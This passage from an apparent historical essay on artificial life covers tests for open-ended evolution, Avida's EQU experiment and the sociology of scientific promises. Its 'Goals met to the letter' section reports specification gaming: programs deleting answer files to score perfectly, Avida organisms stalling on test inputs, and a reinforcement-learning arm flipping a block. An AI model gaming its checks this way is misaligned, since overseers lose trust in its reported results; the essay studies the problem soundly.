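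Maley judged his models only while they were still filling up. He argued that this was the fair comparison, because life on Earth also seems to be in its growth phase. Most sunlight still goes unused, and the number of molecules on the planet limits how diverse life can ever become. But he wrote that "no one would be satisfied" with his third model as an example of open-ended evolution, because its niches were fixed from outside and its parasites would never surprise anybody. He wanted future tests to require that organisms create their own niches, and he hoped for a measure of complexity so that tests could also require complexity to keep growing.

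Alastair Channon, whose own system came next, disputed that Maley's models had passed. The third model had less new activity than its shadow, the fourth had lower mean activity than its shadow, and Maley had run both only through their early growth. Maley had already answered the first objection. New activity was rising in the third model and falling in its shadow, so he expected the model to overtake the shadow. But it had not yet done so, and Channon seems right that neither model met the 1998 standard. His objection about early growth also applies to the fossil record, which may show only the growth phase of a system with a ceiling. Anyone who disqualifies Maley's models for that reason should also doubt the result for life.

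### Geb

Channon's system, Geb, is a 20-by-20 grid with at most one agent per square. Each agent has a small neural network, which takes its inputs from the networks of nearby agents and controls five actions: mating with the agent in front, killing it, turning left, turning right and moving forward. Geb has no scoring rule. Which genes spread depends only on which agents mate and which ones other agents kill.

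Every run starts with agents whose genome is a single 0. Genomes then lengthen because recombination cuts the two parents' strings one position apart. According to the fullest account, Channon's *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (2006), the first species to dominate always consisted of agents that turned in tight circles while trying to kill and mate. They used signals from neighbours of their own species to keep each other moving. "Rebels" then appeared that could detect those signals, turn to face a circling agent, and hold that direction while attacking. Later species behaved differently again, but Channon could not work out what they were doing.

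Channon needed the statistics to show whether evolution was continuing. He used part of a genetic rule as his component. Each rule says which kind of neuron it applies to, which neurons replace it, and how to connect them. He ignored the middle part, where many mutations make no difference, and counted only rules that agents used to build their networks.

*Passing the ALife test* (Channon, 2001) reports 20 runs. A typical one lasted six million time steps and included more than 580 million births. Mean activity climbed much faster than in the shadow, and new activity stayed positive. Three runs went wrong. Two populations practically died out, and in the third a mutation spread that stopped agents from reproducing. Channon blamed the small population size. He had some evidence for this in the third run, where a few agents he added from other runs quickly displaced the existing ones.

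Geb and life passed the test in different ways. Among fossil families, diversity grows while mean activity stays bounded. In Geb, diversity cannot keep growing because there is room for only 400 agents with at most 20 neurons each, so mean activity has to grow instead. Bedau and colleagues had mentioned this possibility in a footnote, where they said they had never observed it, and Channon added it to the table as another form of unbounded activity. Some of the difference may come from what each study counted. Channon pointed out that humans share many genes with mice, flies and plants, so counting life's genes instead of fossil families might give a result more like Geb's.

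### Repairing the test

Channon then argued that his own result "cannot be considered conclusive", for two reasons.

One problem with the test was that the shadow population, which starts out identical to the real one, drifts away from it. After millions of steps of random selection, its genomes are nothing like the real ones, so it no longer shows how chance alone would change the real population.

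Channon also objected to the test's use of the mean. If a system with 100 components keeps one of them forever while the rest come and go, its mean activity at time t is at least t/100, which grows without limit, so a single ancient gene could produce a pass. Channon thought the test should use the median, which depends on typical components. When he calculated Geb's median activity and subtracted the shadow's, the result appeared to be bounded, which meant a fail. He published the graph, but he didn't trust the fail any more than the pass, since both depended on the drifting shadow.

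A year later Channon (2002), in *Improving and still passing the ALife test*, offered a repair. Every 1,000 steps, the program resets the shadow to an exact copy of the real population and lets it run under random selection until the next check. A component gains a point if it survives in the real run but not in the shadow, and loses one if it survives only in the shadow:

normalised change = (1 if present in the real run, otherwise 0) − (1 if present in the shadow, otherwise 0)

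A useless component should gain and lose equally often, so its score wanders around zero. The lowest score therefore shows roughly how far luck alone can move a score. In 20 new runs, no score fell as low as −30, so Channon counted a component as useful once its score reached +30.

Geb passed again, this time on the median as well as the mean. The result describes only 15 of the 20 runs, because the other five ended in near-extinction or stagnation. This is fairly good evidence that Geb kept producing and retaining useful new genes for as long as Channon watched. It is much weaker evidence of the kind of evolution Ray had hoped for. Channon admitted that it was impossible in practice to identify new behaviours as they emerged, so nobody could say what the new genes were for.

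Stout and Spector (2005), in *Validation of evolutionary activity metrics for long-term evolutionary dynamics*, checked whether the test would pass systems that were obviously not lifelike, because they suspected that nobody had done so properly. The systems they built included populations that changed only by chance, populations with a fixed goal, and populations whose goal changed at regular intervals. None of them passed, and Stout and Spector attributed much of this to Channon's way of scoring each component. They thought a passing system would need a world where further innovation was always necessary and possible, but where old innovations stayed useful. Simple goals don't seem to create such a world.

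Their study supports the test, though it covers only the tricks they tried. It doesn't address a concern from the 1998 paper, that the researcher has to choose the components before the run, so the statistics can't directly register a new kind of component. Someone counting single cells, for example, would have no count of animals. Bedau and colleagues expected a big innovation to show up indirectly, since the origin of animals would also have produced a burst of new cell types. At a 2015 workshop in York, David Ackley objected that fixing the components in advance makes it impossible to detect major transitions, which he considered the most important part of open-ended evolution.

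### From one definition to several

In 2000, while Channon was testing Geb, participants at the seventh artificial life conference compiled a list of 14 open problems for the field, modelled on the one David Hilbert had set mathematicians a century earlier. The problems concerned how life arises from non-living matter, what living systems can and cannot do, and how life relates to minds, machines and culture. Only one was directly about open-ended evolution, but Standish counted five others closely connected to it. The published list had nine authors, including Bedau, Packard and Ray.

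In *Artificial life: sustainable self-replicating systems*, Gershenson and Čejková (2021) wrote in a single sentence that none of the 14 problems had been solved, without discussing them individually or mentioning Geb. They took open-ended evolution to mean that a program produces ever-increasing complexity, which the activity statistics had never measured, so Geb could pass the 1998 test and still leave this problem unsolved.

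The York workshop dealt with the confusion by dividing the goal. Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, in *Open-Ended Evolution* (2016), the workshop's report, listed several kinds of open-endedness and separated the signs of open-ended evolution from theories about what causes it. The 2019 overview by Packard, Bedau and five colleagues revised the list after two more workshops. Channon, in *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*, sets out how the two lists correspond:

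| A system keeps producing (2016) | A system keeps producing (2019) |
|---|---|
| New adaptations; new kinds of entities; more complex entities; more complex interactions | Interesting new kinds of entities and interactions |
| Improvements in the capacity to evolve | Improvements in the capacity to evolve |
| Major transitions | Major transitions |
| – | Changes of meaning |

Geb's result covers only new adaptations, the first item on the 2016 list. A system can satisfy even that item trivially. If genomes are strings of any length and the environment favours longer ones, evolution will produce new adaptations forever by adding digits. Channon therefore told the York workshop that a system must also accumulate its successes. But he didn't want to make growing complexity part of the definition, because researchers could then no longer ask whether open-ended evolution causes it.

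Other researchers replaced the old statistics or added to them. In 2019, Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues proposed separate measures of change, novelty, diversity and complexity. They also replaced the shadow with a simpler filter that keeps only components whose descendants survive for many generations. Channon objected that descendants can survive by luck, which was the problem the shadow was meant to solve. *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (2026) introduces another measure, borrowed from physics, as an alternative to uninterpretable complexity scores from neural networks.

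### Did the field move the goal?

An unfriendly critic could call this moving the goalposts. In 1998 Bedau and colleagues offered a "feasible, objective, quantitative test of success". Maley claimed a pass the next year and asked for stricter requirements. Geb passed in 2001, and its designer immediately criticized the test. Without those changes, the field would have had to say it had reached one of its highest goals with 400 agents whose behaviour nobody could explain. The later lists could also protect researchers from failure, because a system that reaches a plateau in one respect may still do well in another. The same people were often involved. Bedau and Channon were two of the York report's three main authors, and Bedau and Packard helped to write its successor.

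The dates fit a kinder explanation better, at least up to 2006. Bedau and colleagues described the problem with new kinds of component in the paper that introduced the test, before any artificial system had passed it. Channon's criticisms counted against his own result, and Geb could have failed his repaired test. Someone trying to protect a claim is unlikely to have published the median graph. The old test became a minimum requirement, making up the first three steps of Channon's later five-step procedure. The remaining steps test whether diversity and complexity keep growing as the system gets bigger.

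Some experimental evidence also supports splitting the goal. Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria (2024), in *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System*, followed one population of digital organisms through ten distinct body forms. Novelty, complexity and adaptation were only loosely related, and sometimes moved in different directions. If that is common, no single number could measure all three. But this was only one population, which they picked out of 40 because of its unusual shape.

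The 2019 list's use of "interesting" is harder to defend, and its authors conceded that the word is vague. Channon's procedure defines a new kind as interesting if it contains a component that has proved useful. But this is one researcher's proposal, and others may prefer a different definition.

A more serious complaint is that so few systems have passed the test that it is hard to know whether it picks out the right ones. Channon still lists Geb as the only self-contained artificial system to have passed the repaired test, and he designed Geb, repaired the test and ran it himself. He said in 2006 that certainty would require applying the test to a range of systems.

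The researchers seem to have learned that their first measure was incomplete, then been slow to try the better one. This makes the claim hard to judge. Artificial life probably achieved open-ended evolution in the early 2000s by the published test, but it did not fulfill the hopes that made people want a test, such as Ray's hope for a digital Cambrian explosion.

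## Avida and the narrower claims that held

Channon could show that Geb kept producing useful genes, but not what they were useful for. Researchers who use Avida, a digital evolution system inspired by Tierra, avoid this problem by choosing an ability in advance and counting how often it evolves. Their best-known claim is much narrower than Ray's and has held up.

The physicist Chris Adami came across Tierra after he arrived at the California Institute of Technology in 1992. *Digital Evolution* (O'Neill, 2003) quotes him as calling Tierra a "proof of concept". Adami wanted a system he could experiment on, as microbiologists do with bacteria, and he created Avida in 1993 with Charles Ofria and Titus Brown. Understanding the software properly took about five more years, because bugs kept sending evolution in strange directions.

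### How Avida differs from Tierra

Avida's organisms, like Tierra's, are short self-copying programs that mutate. Tierra's organisms can run each other's code, but each Avida organism normally has its own memory and occupies one square of a grid. It affects the others mainly by placing its offspring on a nearby square, which kills any organism already there. This makes Avida duller than Tierra, but it also makes it easier to work out why one organism did better than another.

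Avida's grid also slows the spread of successful organisms, because a new design can spread only from square to square. In Tierra, a successful organism could quickly displace others anywhere in the soup, so the population became uniform and could stop improving. In *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"* (1994), Adami and Brown compared 40 runs of Tierra with 20 of Avida and found that long-lived genomes were relatively rarer in Tierra. They took this as a sign that Avida keeps more kinds of organism alive at once.

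The biggest change was that Avida's organisms could get extra processor time by doing tasks the experimenter had chosen. Ray had deliberately avoided scoring his creatures. Avida is a compromise, since its organisms still have to copy themselves but are also rewarded for other tasks. Adami and Brown chose addition of two numbers as the task. An organism normally got 30 units of time per turn. It got 7 more for reading or writing a number, 30 more for repeating a number it had read, and 100 more for a correct sum. It could receive each bonus up to three times.

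They then ran the experiment 640 times, with various mutation rates and two population sizes, and reported the fraction of runs in which organisms evolved the ability to add before a deadline. Ray had seldom repeated an experiment hundreds of times. The larger populations succeeded over a wider range of mutation rates. When the mutation rate was too high, the organisms could no longer pass on what they had evolved.

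### The EQU experiment

Richard Lenski, a microbiologist at Michigan State University, had been evolving bacteria in his laboratory since 1988. He tried Avida by repeating an earlier study of bacterial mutations, and the results agreed. In 2003 he, Ofria, Adami and the philosopher Robert Pennock used it to study an old problem in evolutionary theory, which is how natural selection could have built an organ like the eye that seems useless until all its parts are in place. Darwin's answer was that simpler versions were already useful, sometimes for other purposes. Avida records every step of an organism's evolution, which fossils rarely do.

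In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues looked for a function called EQU, short for "equals", which compares two 32-bit strings and gives a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. With four-bit strings, 1100 and 1010 give 1001. Of the 26 instructions in the organisms' language, only nand did any logic. It gives a 0 where both strings have a 1, and a 1 everywhere else, so the same two strings give 0111. EQU requires at least five nands, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

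Each run began with 3,600 copies of a hand-written ancestor program that could copy itself but could not perform any logic operations. Thirty-five of its 50 instructions did nothing. Copying errors introduced about one mutation for every four or five offspring, and a run lasted about 16,000 generations.

In the main experiment, nine logic functions earned a reward. Performing one of them multiplied an organism's energy, and therefore its speed, by 2ⁿ, where n is the smallest number of nands the function takes. The factor was 2 for the easiest functions and 32 for EQU. Lenski and colleagues then changed which functions paid:

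| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and the others, except for one or two | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

If the rewards for simpler functions made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as 23 to 0 only about four times in a billion. Populations rewarded only for EQU also tried more genomes, about 21 million each on average, compared with 12 million when all nine functions were rewarded, so a lack of attempts doesn't explain their failures. Zero out of 50 doesn't prove that EQU can't evolve this way, since a true success rate of up to about 6% could give the same result. But rewarding the simpler functions clearly helped a great deal. No particular one of them was essential, because at least one population evolved EQU under each of the 36 combinations of missing rewards (middle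 row of the table).

### Harmful mutations on the way

Lenski and colleagues traced one successful population in full. EQU appeared with the 111th genetic change in the line of descent that led to it. Of the 111 changes, 45 made the organism fitter, 48 made no difference and 18 were harmful. Most of the harmful ones were slight, but change 110 destroyed the ability to perform NAND, one of the simplest functions, and cut fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had the resulting genome, and the next change produced EQU.

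The researchers tested whether EQU depended on the harmful mutation or the mutation just happened to be present when EQU appeared. They reversed it in the first organism that could perform EQU, and the organism lost the function, so the mutation was necessary, at least in that genome. In five of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the mutation just before EQU appeared was harmful, and the same test showed that three of those five mutations were needed for EQU.

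This finding held in a later, more direct test. *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013) compared ordinary Avida populations with others in which the software blocked every harmful mutation. The ordinary populations ended up fitter because some harmful mutations had led to improvements that were otherwise out of reach.

### What the experiment establishes

The study shows that random mutation and natural selection can build a function that depends on dozens of instructions, and can do so by many routes, provided that some simpler functions are also useful. The number of instructions EQU needed varied from 17 to 43 among the 23 populations, although the count could miss some because of built-in redundancy.

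This is enough to refute one general argument against evolution. Supporters of intelligent design call a system "irreducibly complex" if removing any part stops it working, and they argue that such a system cannot have evolved step by step. In the population that Lenski and colleagues traced, the first organism with EQU had evolved step by step, yet removing any one of 35 of its 60 instructions destroyed the function. Of those 35, 22 were also needed for simpler functions.

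The experiment does not show that any real organ evolved like this. That requires evidence that simpler versions of the organ were useful, such as the light-sensitive patches of flatworms. Lenski told O'Neill that the study "does not address the origin of life". It also has little to do with open-ended evolution, because only nine functions were rewarded and the traced population evolved all of them. Avida therefore supports the idea that Tierra stopped because its world offered too little to do, but it does not show how to build a world that keeps offering new things to do.

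An obvious complaint is that the researchers rigged the experiment by rewarding a convenient series of intermediate steps. Lenski and colleagues anticipated this and replied that useful intermediate steps are exactly what evolutionary theory requires. That is a good answer if the question is whether Darwin's mechanism can work, but it leaves open how often nature provides such steps and how closely spaced they are.

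The size of the rewards is a more serious limitation. The rewards multiplied together, so an organism that performed all nine functions ran about 33 million times as fast as one of the same length that performed none. According to *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, no new logic functions evolved when the benefits were small. The 46% figure therefore applies only to one set-up. Discover (2005) reported that when Ofria later limited the supply of numbers that organisms used for their calculations, several kinds of organism coexisted and every population evolved EQU, in a fifth of the time.

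Some biologists saw no value in the work. Francisco Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, told O'Neill that computers "can give you only what you put in". That was true of the rewards, but the researchers did not put in any of the 23 solutions, or the discovery that breaking one function could be a step towards another.

### Goals met to the letter

The second lasting finding is that evolving systems often satisfy a goal as literally stated, but in a way its designer did not foresee. This finding came mostly from experiments that went wrong. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains first-hand accounts of such cases.

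In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks, with small neural networks to move the joints. He wanted them to travel over land, so he scored each creature by its average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve legs or a snake-like wriggle. Instead, they became tall and stiff and gained speed by falling over, and some added a somersault to go further. To prevent this, Sims had to let the creatures settle before measuring their speed. Creatures that propelled themselves evolved later and became some of the best-known products of digital evolution.

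A second case is GenProg, which repairs faulty software by mutating it and keeping the versions that pass the most tests. Researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes put numbers in the wrong order. Their tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order. In another experiment, programs were scored on how closely their output matched correct answers stored in files. One version deleted the files, and because there was nothing left to compare, it and all its competitors received perfect scores.

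The third case happened in Avida. Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with high mutation rates while preventing them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the software paused and measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the software killed it. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise again.

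Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Some evolved organisms stopped copying themselves when they received those numbers, and copied themselves quickly the rest of the time. He described them as "playing dead", but they didn't need to know anything about the test. A fast mutant that happened to stall on those inputs would survive, and its descendants would soon outnumber the slower organisms.

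Ofria first gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Organisms then evolved to perform the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still benefit from them afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

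The collection is good evidence that such things happen in many systems and to competent people, but poor evidence of how often. Lehman and colleagues asked digital evolution mailing lists for surprising stories, received 90 and published 32, so uneventful experiments had no chance of being included. Surprises can also be undercounted, because researchers usually fix the problem and publish only the final, successful runs. Lehman and colleagues thought mistaken goals were probably the most common kind of surprise in their field, and suggested a survey to measure how often researchers are surprised.

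They also pointed out that AI safety researchers worried about the same problem. Those researchers came to call it specification gaming, which *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Victoria Krakovna, of the AI company DeepMind, kept a public list of examples that drew on several earlier lists, including the one by Lehman and colleagues. By 2020 it had about 60 entries. Many came from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead of stacking it.

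Reinforcement learning isn't evolution, but the comparison is fair because both methods favour whatever scores well and neither has access to what the designer meant. Krakovna and colleagues also argued that a better learning algorithm can find intricate loopholes that a worse one would miss, so specifying goals correctly may matter more as AI improves. This is plausible, but the old anecdotes don't test it. A test would keep the goal fixed and vary the strength of the search. Krakovna and colleagues also gave an example of a good surprise, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts and proved pivotal in a game against the champion Lee Sedol.

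### Larger claims by the same people

The EQU claim was easy to check because it concerned one function, compared populations with and without rewards for simpler functions, and gave the number of successes out of 50. The 2003 paper uses the phrase "digital life", but its result doesn't depend on the organisms being alive in any sense. The anecdotes are less rigorous, since nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened. But each one records the intended goal and what evolved instead, and closing the loophole was a rough control. If Sims's creatures stopped toppling once falling no longer raised their scores, the scoring rule had very probably caused the toppling.

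These researchers were not always so careful. In the paper that reported their 640 runs, Adami and Brown wrote that there was "no fundamental limit to the complexity achievable" with their method, given enough time. Ray was similarly optimistic about Tierra, and they had no more evidence than he did. Lehman and colleagues suggested that evolutionary surprise might be a universal property of complex evolving systems, but 32 selected stories are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

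Members of the Avida team also discussed whether its digital organisms could count as alive. Pennock told Discover that if natural selection is central to the definition of life, "then these things count". He thought they were getting close to having a metabolism too. Boden would have disagreed, because an organism in Avida uses processor time but does not build a body. Ofria suggested that a living organism could be considered just a channel that passes information to its offspring.

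The EQU result doesn't depend on any of this. The Avida team put their software online, and creationists downloaded it repeatedly to look for a fatal flaw. By 2005, according to Ofria, they had found only minor glitches. They could not have checked the claim about unlimited complexity this way, because every run has to end.

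## Why the claims were made and how they were withdrawn

Adami and Brown, Ray, and Langton knew the weak points of their own work, so ignorance doesn't explain why they claimed so much. Adami and Brown's paper includes both a careful count of 640 runs and a claim about unlimited complexity that couldn't be checked. Ray reported open-ended evolution in Tierra along with the first sign that it was stopping. Langton warned that lambda was a rough measure, but he also suggested that life might have begun at the edge of chaos.

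Some other explanations come from the sociology of expectations, the study of how statements about a technology's future gain support, direct people's work and later change. Sociologists in this field mostly ask what a forecast does for the people who make it and believe it, rather than whether it is correct. That makes their work more useful for explaining the artificial life claims than for judging them, since a forecast can attract money and still be right.

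### Promises and requirements

The sociologist Harro van Lente argued that a technological promise is like an unwritten contract. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) quotes his view that promises "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions". Once enough people accept a promise, it becomes a requirement. Researchers who said that something could be done are then expected to do it, and other people make plans that depend on it.

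Brown and Michael studied xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients, and one of their interviews gives a good example of this hardening. A British regulator recalled that whole-organ transplants had once seemed "just round the corner". The regulatory committee therefore had a transplant surgeon but no neurologists or neurosurgeons, although researchers were also interested in putting animal cells into the brain.

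In artificial life, the best example is open-ended evolution. Seven years after Ray reported it in Tierra, Bedau and colleagues had a test for it and considered building a system that could pass the test one of the field's highest priorities. Channon then spent years trying to build such a system. But participants at the 1987 workshop already wanted open-ended evolution, so the goal can't have come from Ray's claim alone.

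The Santa Fe Institute had good reason to welcome bold claims, but it is harder to show that promises brought in money. Horgan reported that the institute had six full-time researchers on site and a 1995 budget of $5 million, about half from the federal government and the rest from private benefactors. He also reported that researchers had repeatedly debated whether to drop the word "complexity" as meaningless, but always kept it because it was so good for public relations. Li Vigni argues in *Hayek at the Santa Fe Institute*, based on interviews and the institute's archives, that its approach to fundraising tended to turn science into a commodity.

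Researchers also tied their projects to causes that people already supported. Hayles describes how Ray presented two proposals at the 1994 artificial life conference, one to protect rain forests in Costa Rica and the other for the network version of Tierra. Ray saw them as complementary, and calling the second a "biodiversity reserve" made it sound like conservation.

None of this shows that a particular claim won a particular grant. The 1990 forecast is even slight evidence against a link between the claims and funding. Farmer and Belin made the boldest promise of the six, but it doesn't seem to have brought in funds, since Farmer left Los Alamos a year later, tired of struggling for research money.

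### Remembering earlier promises

Brown and Michael were mainly interested in how people use their memories of old promises. They read material on xenotransplantation going back two decades or more, ran focus groups with members of the public, and interviewed researchers, surgeons, regulators and patients' representatives. They asked the interviewees what they had once expected, and how xenotransplantation compared with newer subjects such as stem cells.

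The interviewees mostly gave the same account. In the early 1990s, genetic engineering seemed to offer pigs whose organs the human immune system would accept, and one British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. One researcher remembered heart surgeons talking as if everyone would get a pig's heart at fifty. People thought the rest would be easy once they had overcome hyperacute rejection, the immune system's immediate attack on a foreign organ, but other immune barriers remained.

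They agreed about the past but disagreed about what it meant for stem cells. A kidney surgeon expected faster progress, because putting a pig's kidney into a person was "going against basic biology" and using stem cells was not. A biotechnology researcher at the Roslin Institute, near Edinburgh, thought stem cells would run into the "same brick walls", because the need to raise money leads to hype in every new field. Brown and Michael usefully distinguish remembering what people once expected of the future, which they call "retrospecting prospects", from using those memories to argue about new expectations, which they call "prospecting retrospects".

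This evidence is limited, since Brown and Michael quote only about half a dozen people. They also gave interviewees the story of promise and disappointment and asked whether it applied to newer technologies, so it isn't surprising that several thought it did. And they warn that people tend to revise their memories of past expectations to fit what happened later.

Later events have also weakened the sceptical lesson. The Roslin researcher said that gene therapy had "died pretty much a death", and wasn't sure that xenotransplantation would ever have a second phase. Regulators have since approved several gene therapies, and in March 2024 surgeons in Boston transplanted a gene-edited pig kidney into a living patient. Ten years of disappointment had given people good reason to doubt the original timetable, but much less reason to think the technology would never work.

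Langton made an argument very like the kidney surgeon's, with AI as the failed field. In a 1993 essay for the programme of Ars Electronica, an arts festival in Austria, he wrote that AI researchers had begun by looking to natural intelligence for its mechanisms, but nobody knew what those were. After an initial "flirt with neural nets", they settled for ordinary step-by-step programming, which had no demonstrable connection with how brains work. He thought artificial life had an advantage because biologists already knew many of the mechanisms behind living behaviour, so it did not need the "initial infidelity that is now coming back to haunt" AI.

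Langton was criticising AI's method, not its broken promises, but he was promoting artificial life by contrast with a field that had disappointed people. Today's sceptics reverse the comparison and treat artificial life as a warning to AI. Horgan had already grouped the two in 1995, when he wrote that AI had produced more "portentous rhetoric than tangible results" and that artificial life had done the same.

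Langton turned out to be partly right about method. He thought any successful approach would probably have to be parallel and distributed, like nature, and AI's later success came largely from the neural networks he said the field had abandoned. But AI researchers achieved this themselves, and they relied heavily on data that people had written. Dismissing AI because of its record up to 1993 would have been a serious mistake.

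### Who was most certain

When the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, he found that the people most confident in the knowledge behind them were those who used it without producing it. The people who produced it were fairly uncertain because they saw everything that could go wrong. Outsiders and competitors also had doubts, for their own reasons. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the research dips in the middle, where the users are.

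If artificial life followed this pattern, we would expect the scientists to have been cautious and the journalists who wrote about them overconfident. The economist Brian Arthur, who worked at the Santa Fe Institute, said something close to this when he told Horgan that "ninety percent" of the exaggerated claims about the institute "came from journalists."

The scientists' own writing doesn't support him. The programme for the 1993 festival included short essays by four artificial life researchers:

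- Langton wrote that technology had brought people to "the verge of creating 'living' artifacts".
- Ray (1993), in *Synthetic Life*, wrote that "synthetic organisms have been created".
- Yaeger (1993), in *Polyworld*, described his simulated ecology as a "seemingly successful attempt to develop nonbiological life in a computer".
- Sims (1993), in *Interactive Evolution*, wrote that whether such things would count as life "is subject to debate".

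Three of the four made strong claims directly to readers, without a journalist reporting them. They were as bold in front of other scientists as they were at an arts festival, which may have encouraged showmanship. Ray announced open-ended evolution in a research paper. In the first issue of the journal *Artificial Life*, Langton wrote that the field would eventually reach beyond biology into "a realm we do not yet have a name for".

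Other Santa Fe researchers made large claims too. John Holland, whom Horgan described as one of the more modest, said in a lecture that the institute's work might reveal general principles for dealing with AIDS, trade balances and mental health. The physicist Per Bak predicted that economics and psychology would become hard sciences "in the next years". Even Arthur, who had blamed the journalists, wondered aloud what Darwin might have discovered with a computer.

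The boldest claims came from scientists, and journalists mostly passed them on. The mathematical biologist Jack Cowan, who had helped found the institute, seems nearer the truth than Arthur. He complained of "tremendous hype" and said that some of its theorists had too high a "mouth-to-brain ratio". Arthur's figure could still be right in a narrow sense, because nobody has counted the exaggerated statements and one scientist's remark can turn up in dozens of newspapers. Horgan was also a journalist with an argument to make, and he chose the quotations.

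### Two roles for one researcher

Brown and Michael noticed that scientists often make confident promises, which doesn't fit MacKenzie's pattern. They suggested that the same scientist can be both a researcher, who sees the difficulties, and an entrepreneur, who uses the research to attract investment and talks like other confident users. If they are right, artificial life researchers should have been cautious when doing research and bold when talking to funders.

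The best evidence on this comes from two anthropologists. Lars Risan's *Artificial Life: A Technoscience Leaving Modernity?* (1997) describes the eight months he spent with artificial life researchers at the University of Sussex in 1994. He gave most of them false names. One, "John", was an AI researcher who enjoyed provoking the group. John thought much of the work was a kind of art or self-expression, and said that the researchers could never admit this without getting into trouble with funding agencies, so they would have to be "closet artists clothed as engineers".

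This supports the idea that researchers speak differently to funders, but according to John, the funders would hear the more modest version, in which the group built useful machines. Risan thought John was exaggerating to stir up debate. Risan could not check, because the group did not invite him to its meeting with the research council that funded some of its work. The remark shows what one person thought funders wanted to hear, which is weaker evidence than a record of what the group told them.

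Public statements don't fit the two roles very well either. In his 1995 proposal, Ray asked strangers to donate computer time, yet plainly explained why evolution in Tierra had stopped. Langton told Horgan, for an article in *Scientific American*, that science might become less "linear" and more "poetic", which is roughly what John thought researchers had to hide.

The other anthropologist, Stefan Helmreich, did fieldwork at the Santa Fe Institute in the 1990s. He recalls in *What Was Life?* (2011) that many of the researchers said they were creating new life in computers as well as simulating it. Yaeger told him there might be a way to measure how alive something is by the information in it. Helmreich had no grants to offer, so fundraising is a poor explanation for what people told him. It also doesn't explain why Ray still believed, decades later, that his creatures had been alive.

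The certainty trough fits some claims better than others. Researchers who work with a system learn about the claims they can test with it. Ray learned that Tierra reached a plateau, and said so. Channon knew Geb better than anyone and was the first to doubt its result. But Ray could not have learned from any number of runs that his creatures were not alive, because that depended on what "alive" means. Being close to the work therefore gave him no reason to be cautious on that question.

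### What made the programs convincing

If most of the researchers were sincere, something about the work must have persuaded them. Helmreich saw one likely cause at a 1994 conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Karl Sims showed videos of his evolved block creatures. The audience, including Helmreich, laughed as the creatures struggled and failed at various tasks. He thought they were funny partly because Sims was visibly not in full control of them. The videos made the creatures look as though they were trying to do something, whereas a printout of the same program would have persuaded nobody.

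This encourages a mistake that Cowan called the "reminiscence syndrome". A researcher sees something on the screen that looks like a biological process and treats the program as a decent model of it, although the resemblance is usually accidental.

Horgan thought a "seductive syllogism" lay behind the whole field: simple rules can produce very complicated patterns in a computer, and the world contains very complicated patterns, so simple rules must lie behind many of the world's patterns. The conclusion doesn't follow, because complicated patterns might also have complicated causes. Horgan credited the refutation to a 1994 paper by the philosopher Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, who argued that nobody can verify a computer model of an open natural system. But the syllogism fails whether or not such models can be verified. Langton was more careful than Horgan's version suggests. In the 1993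 essay he called simple causes an "exciting possibility" and proposed looking for them.

In *Silicon Second Nature* (1998), Helmreich also pointed to the stories the researchers told about themselves, in which they tended to be gods of the worlds they had made or digital Darwins exploring a frontier. These stories may explain much of their language, but plenty of programmers grew up with the same stories and never thought their programs were alive.

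### "Fact-free science"

John Maynard Smith, a leading evolutionary biologist at Sussex who had pioneered the use of mathematics in biology, told Horgan that artificial life was "basically a fact-free science". He had taken an early interest in the Santa Fe Institute and twice spent a week there. He said that on his last visit he was the only person who mentioned a fact, and that people thought it in rather bad taste.

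Researchers in the field had been making much the same criticism. In 1994 one of the Sussex group, whom Risan calls "Terrence", gave a talk on how to do "real science" with simulations. He complained that most artificial life researchers built "amusing, overly complex systems" instead of running simple experiments. He wanted them to start from known biological problems and publish in biology journals. Most of the researchers Risan asked said they basically agreed. One who didn't, "Gregory", said he avoided the problem by claiming to be an engineer.

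Agreeing with Terrence did not attract biologists. The Sussex group hosted an international conference that year and persuaded Maynard Smith to speak, but few other biologists came. An organiser of the previous conference in the series said that several biologists had declined to attend that one too, with "good excuses". The organisers of the 1995 European artificial life conference wrote that the field's survival depended heavily on the presence of biologists.

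The shortage of facts at Santa Fe may have had a more mundane cause. *The Santa Fe Institute's economic and geographical influence on the computational bent* (Li Vigni, 2025) found that the institute had little money for facilities and ended up in a residential area on the edge of town. Neighbours and the local administration stopped it from building laboratories that might have been harmful, whereas computers were cheap and didn't alarm anyone. This suggests that the institute relied on simulation partly because of its circumstances, although it could still have worked with other people's data.

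Maynard Smith's remark was fair to much of what he saw but too sweeping for the whole field. Bedau and colleagues later analysed the fossil record, and Lenski checked Avida against results from real bacteria.

### How the six claims ended

"Withdrawn" covers several outcomes. Another experiment can publicly refute a claim. Its supporters can redefine it, narrow it, postpone it or stop repeating it. Some claims are still open.

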